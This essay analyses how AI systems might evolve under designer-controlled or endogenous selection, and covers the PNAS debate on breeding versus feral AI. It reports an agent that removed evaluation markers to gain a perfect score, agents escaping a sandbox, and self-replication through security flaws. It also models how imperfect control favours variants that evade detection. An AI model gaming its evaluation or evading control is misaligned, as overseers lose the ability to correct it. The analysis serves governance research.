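| Tierra | No one, though the reaper counts errors | The programs, sometimes with a neighbour's code | The reaper | Fixed memory, and processor time | How programs copy, and how much processor time they get |

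Sorting the systems by any single column would not produce this order. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents produce their own offspring, but a formula selects the parents. In mEDEA, a built-in program copies all the robots' genomes, but no score determines which genomes spread. Only Spore.fun's agents depend on resources from outside the experiment, and its developers still set the condition for reproducing.

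We can see what each feature contributes by adding them one at a time to a genetic algorithm, whose designer controls almost everything. According to Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, plant and animal breeders could for millennia interfere only with survival and mating. Computers let experimenters also design the genomes, mutation and recombination. In a typical evolutionary algorithm, births and deaths happen together at set times, any individual can mate with any other, and the population stays the same size, whereas natural populations vary in size and sometimes go extinct.

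### Copying by the variants themselves

If the program still picks parents by score but each parent has to copy itself, variants that copy badly leave fewer offspring than their scores alone would give them, so selection favours reliable copying. A variant that the program never picks leaves no offspring, however well it copies.

Self-copying is also a matter of degree. Taylor points out that a Tierra program copies only its instructions. The system supplies the offspring's registers, stack and instruction pointer, which hold the working state of its simulated processor. Even if these parts could vary, they could evolve only in ways the designer had provided for.

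*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that evolutionary algorithms use artificial selection because they impose life, death and reproduction on individuals from outside, whereas self-replicators undergo natural selection. The table suggests that this distinction is too simple, since Avida combines self-copying with a list of rewards set by the researchers, while mEDEA has endogenous fitness without self-copying.

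It matters more whether variants can make copies beyond those the designer allots, and whether they inherit differences in how many they make.

### An illustration with two variants

In this invented example, variant A scores 3 and variant B scores 1. Each generation, the designer gives every individual a number of copies equal to its score divided by the population's average score. Each B also makes r copies of itself. Random removal then returns the population to its original size without favouring either variant.

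If p is the share of A in the population, the average score is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. The number of copies per individual is

A: 3 / (1 + 2p)

B: 1 / (1 + 2p) + r

B spreads when it gets more copies than A, which happens when

r > 2 / (1 + 2p)

The right-hand side is close to 2 when A is rare and falls to 2/3 as A takes over.

| Copies each B makes of itself (r) | Outcome | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
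| Below 2/3 | A takes over | 3 |
| 0.8 | 75% A, 25% B | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50% A, 50% B | 2 |
| 1.5 | 17% A, 83% B | 1.33 |
| Above 2 | B takes over | 1 |

Between 2/3 and 2, both variants persist because the designer allocates a fixed total of copies, averaging one per individual. When A is rare, each A gets almost three copies. When A is common, each A competes mainly with other As and gets little more than one. The number of copies B makes of itself does not depend on any individual's score. Fitness is therefore frequency-dependent and partly endogenous, even though the designer's score has the simple form f(x).

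The designer could respond by raising A's score. If A scored 101 and r were 1, A would make up 99% of the population. B would never disappear, because in a population of As, each A gets exactly one copy no matter how high its score, while a single B among them gets slightly more than one. If r were 1.5, no score could keep A's share above two-thirds. To eliminate B, the designer would have to limit its self-copying or remove it directly.

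If A copied itself as often as B, A would win again, but more slowly. When the two are equally common and neither copies itself, A gets 1.5 copies for B's 0.5, three times as many. If each also makes one copy of itself, A's advantage falls to 2.5 against 1.5. Equal self-copying weakens the designer's selection, but only a heritable difference in self-copying can reverse it.

In the example, r is fixed, but reproductive behaviour can also evolve. In Baptista's simulations, agents acted on evolved lists of rules. Reproduction had no hard-coded conditions, but populations still evolved ways of reproducing that could sustain them.

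### Removal and the cost of staying alive

Mattiussi and Floreano (2003) argue that evolutionary computing has neglected elimination, and they propose an algorithm that models it explicitly. In the two-variant example, if B survives removal only half as often as A, B spreads only when r is above 5/(1 + 2p), which is at least 5/3. When r is 1, A therefore takes over the population instead of sharing it with B. A designer who cannot prevent self-copying can still control which copies last, although Ofria's experience in Avida shows that this can be difficult.

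Variants can also remove one another by overwriting, as they did in the BFF soup. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021), overwriting begins once a single ancestor's descendants have filled a fixed amount of storage.

If a genetic algorithm's score still determines how many copies each individual gets, overwriting would shift control to the evolving systems only if some variants were better than others at avoiding being overwritten. Replacing a random individual with each new copy would have the same effect as the random removal in the example.

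Another way to change which variants survive is to make them use up a resource, such as energy, to stay alive. Even the highest-scoring variant then dies if it runs out. How much control this takes from the designer depends on how variants get the resource. The energy of Watson and colleagues' robots was largely equivalent to the designers' score, whereas in PolyWorld Yaeger did not have to decide whether foraging or cannibalism was better.

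Taylor notes that some systems, such as Echo, require agents to gather resources before reproducing but do not build the agents' bodies from those resources. The requirement is therefore essentially arbitrary. A recent review, *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution*, recommends that researchers state which energy costs they count, how they represent intake and how they calculate whether an agent is viable. These details would help readers judge whether an energy store acts as a hidden score.

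### Partners and overlapping generations

Partner choice lets the population partly determine who reproduces. If the algorithm selects one parent by the designer's score and that parent chooses the other, a low-scoring variant can have offspring when high scorers prefer it. If the algorithm selects both parents by score, variants' preferences don't affect who reproduces.

In embodied evolution, mate choice often depends on little more than which robots are nearby. Bredeche and colleagues note that designers can instead limit mates to robots with similar genes or behaviour. According to Peterson and colleagues, local mating helps preserve diversity but can favour robots that cluster together over robots that explore.

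Chatzinikolaou (2012) investigated whether selection could use reputation among agents instead of direct observation of fitness. If reputation closely follows the designer's score, this changes little. But if an agent's reputation outlasts its good performance, the agent could keep reproducing after its score has fallen.

Partner choice can disappear if variants can evolve another way to reproduce. Taylor reports that when researchers introduce sexual reproduction into worlds of this kind, simpler asexual variants tend to emerge and eventually replace the sexual ones. PolyWorld's agents cannot evolve asexual reproduction because the mating rule is fixed.

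Generations overlap when parents remain in the population alongside their offspring. *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines* (2020) has separate settings for survival selection and reproductive selection but uses the same fitness measure for both. In some of its experiments, parents compete with their own offspring for survival. With a shared measure, overlap can strengthen the designer's control, because a high scorer can remain a parent for many generations.

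Overlap has a different effect if variants reproduce on their own schedules. One variant might leave two offspring after a day and then die, while another leaves three after two days. A genetic algorithm that rewards offspring per lifetime would favour the second. If both breed freely, the first has four grandchildren by the time the second has three offspring, so the first lineage grows faster.

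### Power over the test or the environment

A variant that can change its own evaluation can win without any of the other features. In the two-variant example, B could win without copying itself if it changed its recorded score from 1 to 4. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers raised its score in a similar way.

Raising every variant's score by the same amount can also weaken the designer's control. If a change to the evaluator added 10 points to both scores, A would score 13 and B 11. The designer would then give them almost equal numbers of copies, and B would take over with an r of only 0.19. Before the change, B could not spread with an r below 2/3.

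The ability to change the environment has no effect on selection in a genetic algorithm whose score does not depend on the environment. It matters when survival or scores do depend on the environment, but neighbours may then share the benefits. In Sannier and Goodman's world, for example, nomads depended on farms that the farmers kept productive.

### Autonomous selection as a gradual transfer

Some engineers have let the individuals in a population carry out selection themselves for practical reasons. When an evolutionary algorithm runs on many computers, a central program that compares all the individuals can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole search stops.

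Letting each individual compare itself only with its neighbours reduces central control. *Peer-to-peer evolutionary algorithms with adaptive autonomous selection* (Wickramasinghe, van Steen and Eiben, 2007) describes an algorithm that goes further by letting each individual decide for itself whether to reproduce and whether to survive.

With no central program to match births to deaths, the population size got out of control. Even a small imbalance can cause this. If births exceed deaths by 4% of the population at each step, a population of 1,000 grows to about 50,000 in 100 steps. If deaths exceed births by 4%, only about 17 remain.

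Wickramasinghe and colleagues therefore let individuals adjust their own selection pressure, using estimates of the population's size and fitness. They maintained these estimates through gossip, a method in which individuals repeatedly exchange information. In a simple form, two individuals replace their estimates of the average fitness with the midpoint of the two. After enough exchanges, all the estimates are close to the true average, although no individual has seen the whole population. The same method can estimate population size. One individual starts with the number 1 and the rest with 0, and in a population of 50, repeated averaging brings every number close to 1/50.

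On a test problem, the algorithm kept the population size stable without central control. The individuals applied the selection operator themselves, but the problem's fitness measure still determined what it favoured. The arrangement depends on individuals following the rule. If a mutation made an individual reproduce regardless of its score, it would gain extra copies in the same way as variant B.

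Bim, Karafotias and colleagues (2012), in *It's fate*, replaced the central loop with "Fate Agents", which carry out the evolutionary operations autonomously. These agents live among the candidate solutions and coevolve with them, so the selection mechanism also evolves. *Evolutionary multiagent systems* describes an approach in which the agents themselves reproduce, and die as a result of competition.

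Robotics researchers have also let robots do all the scoring and selection, using a measure the researchers chose. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) reviews some algorithms in which fitter robots pass their genes to less fit ones. *An investigation of environmental influence on the benefits of adaptation mechanisms* replaces mEDEA's random draw with a choice weighted by relative fitness. Each robot measures its change in energy against the average and spread among robots in range. A robot that gains 30 units where its neighbours average 20 can therefore outrank one that gains 60 where its neighbours average 70.

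### Endogenous does not mean unconfined

Discussions of evolving AI often merge the question of whether selection is endogenous with the question of whether the system is closed. The ecosystem scenario in Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* combines them by describing selection that arises from open environments. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. These are the right things to ask about the source of fitness, but the answers do not show whether the evolving systems can affect anything outside the experiment.

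Tierra's selection is endogenous, but the system is confined to Ray's simulated computer. Spore.fun is closer to the reverse, since its agents interacted with strangers but reproduced under a rule the developers set. Pedigree dogs are similar, because they live among the public but breeders choose which dogs mate. An ordinary genetic algorithm has designer-specified fitness and is confined. Wild animals are neither confined nor selected by a designer's criteria, and none of the eight AI systems clearly matches them.

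The source of selection helps predict which traits will evolve, while confinement limits whom those traits can affect and makes the system easier to stop. Stronger confinement would not have prevented parasites from evolving in Tierra. A flaw in the Darwin Gödel Machine's sandbox would not by itself have changed how the program picked parents, but it might have let an agent reach the code that picked them.

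Openness can also affect selection. If agents can obtain money or computing power from outside the system, the designer no longer sets the total supply, and the agents may find ways to survive that the designer never considered.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but think it will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to have a reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment is evolvable enough to justify controls. One example of such controls is central human control of reproduction, which Müller and colleagues recommend, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

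Their assessment would cover at least five properties:

- autonomous replication or creation of new instances
- heritable persistence of prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- selection pressures from rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance, survival or evasion
- access to an environment, for example through browsers, cloud resources or robots

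Developers of high-impact agentic systems would also have to keep lineage records of components such as prompts, memory states, model merges and reward models.

| Feature | Closest part of the proposal | What the proposal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by the variants | Autonomous replication | How much of the copying the system still does |
| Survival paid for with acquired resources | Market performance, and a ban on autonomous cloud acquisition | Whether agents must pay to survive |
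| Removal by competition | Survival as a selection pressure, and revocable agents | Whether variants displace one another |
| Partner choice | Merging as a source of variation | Who chooses what to merge |
| Overlapping generations | No direct equivalent | How long parents keep reproducing |
| Heritable influence on copying | Heritable persistence | Whether inherited differences affect the number of copies |
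| Power over the evaluator or environment | Environmental access, and records of reward models | Whether variants can change their own evaluation |

The criteria track self-copying and access to the environment well. They are weaker on the source of selection, because they treat benchmarks and survival as the same thing. Tierra has the first four properties but no access to an outside environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has all five, since its agents produce modified offspring and can run commands inside a sandbox. It would therefore seem at least as evolvable as Tierra by these criteria, although researchers' benchmarks largely determine which of its agents reproduce. That ranking is defensible for assessing risk, because Tierra can't affect anyone outside, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a deployment is closer to breeding or to an ecosystem.

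Continual Harness, which Rana and Singh cite as an example of why assessment is urgent, raises a similar problem. They describe an agent that can revise its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. This involves variation and persistence, but one agent changing itself is not a population in which some variants leave more descendants than others.

The proposed release thresholds are non-numerical safeguards that a deployment either has or lacks. Developers would have to rule out agents acquiring cloud resources autonomously or deploying themselves unsupervised, sign agents and make them revocable, run them in sandboxes, log high-risk tool calls independently, and carry out shutdown tests planned in advance. These safeguards could reduce the danger, but they don't measure how evolvable a system is.

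Counting unauthorised copies would not be enough either. In the two-variant example, if half the population is B and r is 0.5, B's self-made copies are 20% of all new copies, yet B is dying out. If 1% of the population is B and r is 1, B's self-made copies are about 1% of new copies, but the ratio of B to A grows by about a third each generation. It would be better to compare how fast variants spread and check whether their offspring inherit the advantage.

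The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose could supply much of the data for such a measure if they also included the number of copies of each variant. Copies that agents made on computers outside the developer's control would be the hardest to count.

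## Is present AI development breeding or natural selection?

A company decides which of its AI models to release and which to develop further, much as a breeder decides which dogs to mate. But it also has to sell those models against competitors' products, and no one controls the whole market. Researchers disagree about whether development under these conditions is breeding or natural selection.

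### Competition among companies and armies

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Organisations want different things from AI, so their systems will vary. Heredity, which he calls retention, only requires new systems to resemble earlier ones, as they do when a company modifies an old model, imitates a rival's or reuses the same training data. Fitness differs because some systems spread further than others. A design that competitors imitate is therefore fit in his sense, even if it never copies itself.

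Web browsers are one of his examples. Chrome gained users by adding features, while Internet Explorer worked badly with more and more websites. Microsoft's monopoly had long protected Internet Explorer, but Microsoft eventually replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks then adds two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to favour selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Such behaviour can spread even if nobody wants a selfish AI. Suppose one company forbids its agents to break the law, while another only tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will generally do better, and rivals will have a reason to adopt similar ones. People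 will also be slower to switch off an AI that runs half their business than one they can easily do without.

In an appendix on breeding, Hendrycks argues that artificial selection "does not easily thwart natural selection". A developer can try to remove selfish traits, but this may make its agents less competitive, and others can still build more selfish ones. It may also be too late to remove a trait once people depend on the agents that have it. Hendrycks expects natural selection to be stronger when AIs adapt quickly, come in many varieties and face intense competition.

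His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they can't read the reasoning of a large neural network in the same way. This suggests that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that AI systems became more selfish. An opaque chess program is no more likely than a transparent one to resist being switched off.

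### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift". They say he uses a broad definition to show that natural selection acts on AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without foresight. Dog breeding, for example, meets the same conditions but has produced many obedient animals.

They describe the difference using Godfrey-Smith's (2009) idea of a Darwinian space. Each dimension is a feature that evolving populations have to varying degrees, such as how accurately they reproduce or how much an individual's success depends on its own traits. Populations that score highly on many dimensions are paradigm cases of natural selection. Others are marginal cases. Empires, for example, grow at different rates but have no clearly defined offspring, and most computer viruses reproduce without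 mutating.

| Dimension | Paradigm cases of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Often changes that engineers design |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a completely new design |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from competitors and older systems |
| Selection | Nobody foresees or plans the outcome | People choose what suits their purposes |

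Boudry and Friederich consider selection the most important of these differences. Even if every mutation in dogs is random, a breeder who picks calm parents will get calmer dogs.

Mixed inheritance is a weaker reason to treat AI as a marginal case of natural selection. Those who give this reason argue that natural selection is less effective when lineages mix, though they acknowledge that bacteria often exchange genes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes that quite different lineages have already evolved. An AI might similarly find and incorporate code that helped it survive. Such exchange makes family trees harder to draw, but it can also speed up adaptation.

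Biologists also disagree about what domestication is. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) object to the usual assumption that domestic species are those under human control, and say that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Calling AI systems "domesticated" therefore settles little by itself. Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on the more specific claim that people choose which AI systems to copy and can choose docile ones.

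### Whether buyers select for safety

Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible while fully controlling their reproduction. They claim only that competition need not produce systems that seek their own survival or dominance.

They cite two industries that became safer despite competition. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can lose its reputation and money. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

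Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways AI differs from these industries. A regulator of nuclear reactors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas AI has so many uses that nobody can easily list what might go wrong. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand large neural networks. They accept that both differences make regulation harder, but Boudry and Friederich see no reason for either to favour selfishness.

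A difference that matters more for their argument is that everyone hears about a plane crash, but someone whose AI assistant has misled them may never find out. Hendrycks expects AI systems to spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. Suppose 60% of customers renew their subscription to an assistant that points out their mistakes, and 70% renew with one that flatters them. A company that keeps the second assistant because of its renewal rate has selected for flattery, perhaps without knowing it. The history of aviation is good evidence that markets can select against harms that buyers notice, but it is little evidence about harms they don't notice.

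### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. People control reproduction in their breeder scenario, but that control erodes in their ecosystem scenario. They argue that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems such as Tierra. They claim only that AI may soon evolve in this way, whereas Hendrycks claims that it already does.

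They also think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, so dairy farmers can select for milk indefinitely without losing control of the herd. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or get around restrictions, so success in breeding for it might itself cause developers to lose control.

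Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. He thinks a desire to escape would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs show that ability can grow without such a desire, but they are a poor comparison for agents that write code and use computer networks, because a chess program can only choose moves, none of which could help it escape. Greater ability may not make an agent try to escape, but if something else does, such as a badly worded instruction, a more capable agent is more likely to succeed.

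Müller and colleagues also warn that attempts to control reproduction, unless perfect, select most strongly for traits that help a system evade control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares this to bacteria and pests evolving resistance to antibiotics and pesticides.

A simple calculation shows the force and limits of this warning. Suppose an escaped agent makes 20 copies of itself before it is lost, and defenders delete 99% of them before they can copy themselves. The agent then leaves 0.2 surviving copies on average, and its lineage soon dies out. If a variant evades detection more often, so that defenders delete only 90% of its copies, it leaves two on average and its numbers double each generation. Without any defence, both would spread equally fast, so the defence gives the variant a tenfold advantage.

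But the same defence makes the variant less likely to arise. An ordinary escaped agent has an average of 0.25 surviving descendants before its line ends (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on), so there are few chances for further mutation. Control can therefore be imperfect, but it must keep every variant, including those nobody has seen yet, below an average of one surviving copy.

### The exchange of July 2026

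Boudry condensed his criticisms into a letter to PNAS, and the journal published a reply by Müller and colleagues on 2 July. Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that he then answered the reply on his own site.

Part of the dispute is about how many people do the selecting. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues object that the domestication analogy assumes central control. They think AI development looks more like ecology than husbandry, because anyone can copy and modify an open model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that domestication has usually happened without central control. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people, who often did not intend to change the breed. He adds that people with different preferences are less likely to produce a single, selfish type of AI.

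This answer works well where preferences differ, as they do over the size of a dog, but it is weaker where selectors share an interest. Most companies that sell AI services would benefit if customers found their product hard to give up, so many independent breeders could still select for that trait.

Müller and colleagues had also warned that later selectors could undo a company's efforts to breed docile systems. A social media platform might favour AI that keeps people scrolling, for example, and criminals might favour AI that evades filters. Boudry agrees that this could cause harm, but he attributes it to human intentions, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. The July reply does not return to the number of selectors.

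Müller and colleagues concentrate instead on what breeders can test. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously in one task out of a million. It has a 99% chance of completing 10,000 realistic tests without failing, but over 100 million tasks in use, people should expect about 100 disasters. Testers would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

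Boudry replies that breeders have nearly always worked like this, selecting dogs for thousands of years by behaviour and appearance while knowing nothing about genes. He concedes that the method has risks, and he and Friederich had already mentioned potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The precedent shows that opacity is normal in breeding, but an AI that copied itself during a rare failure might be much harder to withdraw than a poisonous potato, which a farmer can stop planting.

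Boudry argued that language models produce deceptive text because they continue stories in the way their training data suggests. A model continuing a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, just as it writes declarations of love in a romance. Müller and colleagues respond that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. An agent could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with heritable variation.

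Boudry answers that biological deception serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes become more common because birds leave it alone. He says that nothing comparable is at stake for a deployed language model, since its propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

This distinction helps predict whether deception will build up over generations, but Müller and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on it. An agent can get more access by deceiving an administrator even if nothing selected it for deception. Boudry also goes too far in denying any link between deception and propagation. He himself describes current AI as sycophantic and attributes this to pressure from companies, regulators and consumers. If users prefer models that tell them what they want to hear, companies have a reason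 to build the next model the same way.

They also disagree about how close an ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite the recent tests in which AI systems copied themselves, some by exploiting security flaws. In April they had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history.

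Müller and colleagues reply that Boudry misread the comparison, which was about regulation. They say that all conceivable routes by which such diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts this, pointing out that many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely source of the next pandemic.

The virus is a poor guide to timing on either reading. Its ancestors had to evolve their ability to infect cells, but an escaped AI would already have the skills its developers trained into it. It might also stay somewhat docile. A commenter on Boudry's earlier essay noted that feral dogs still resemble domestic dogs more than wolves, even after generations without human control.

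Another reader cited the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident shows that confinement can fail. It would be evidence of feral evolution only if some agents had left more copies than others because of traits the copies inherited, and the reader described nothing of this kind.

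Boudry thinks that self-replicating AI will probably escape human control eventually, through an accident or a malicious act. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping to hunt down harmful AI, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Müller and colleagues are more worried because AI and people use some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator would eventually divert some that people need to survive. The comparison with parasites works only while AI depends on people as a parasite depends on its host. It does now, because people run the power stations and repair the computers.

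This dispute rests on a disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore what people lose by avoiding a technology. He argues, for instance, that opposition to nuclear power led to many deaths from air pollution. But he is open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, so their remaining disagreement is largely about whether AI poses such a risk.

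### Evidence that would help

Hendrycks counts success in the market as natural selection because competition limits what any one developer can choose. Boudry and Friederich count it as a form of breeding because people still choose. Neither is quite right by the definitions used here. The selection is artificial because customers and companies decide which systems to copy. But much of it resembles Darwin's unconscious selection, because nobody specifies the traits that result.

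To distinguish natural selection from breeding, researchers could test whether traits that neither buyers nor developers want become more common because they help sales. They could measure flattery or resistance to shutdown in successive models and check whether models with more of these traits gain customers when price and ability are similar. They could also record whether companies remove such a trait after discovering it, even at a cost. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies to improve alignment and that newer models score better on alignment tests. This supports the domestication view, unless the models have only become better at passing the tests.

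It is also unclear whether controlling copying is enough when evaluation is imperfect. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, researchers controlled which agents became parents, yet one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation relied on. To study this over many generations, researchers could plant a hidden flaw in some members of a population and ask evaluators who don't know about it to choose the parents. If the flaw spread, that would show that controlling copying is not enough to keep the population safe. Boudry and Friederich could fairly reply that a flaw is not the same as selfishness, so the experiment would also have to track whether systems became better at getting themselves copied in ways the evaluators did not want.

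How soon uncontrolled reproduction could begin depends on several things that current tests mostly examine separately. After an agent copies itself in a laboratory, the copies would still have to keep running and inherit differences that affect their success. Stronger evidence of natural selection would be a population outside anyone's control that averaged more than one surviving copy per agent, with some inherited variants spreading faster than others. Regulators would want earlier warning signs, such as agents that could pay for their own computing and restore themselves after deletion.

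### Proposals to control replication

Despite these disagreements, both sides of the PNAS exchange want to restrict self-replication. Müller and colleagues propose limiting when AI systems can replicate, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. They want reproduction to stay under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Hendrycks puts more weight on reducing competition, and urges companies and countries to cooperate and do more research on AI safety.

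A ban on self-replicating agents would do little about the systems that worry Hendrycks most, because companies would still copy them for profit. Central control of all reproduction would cover those systems, but it would be hard to combine with open models.
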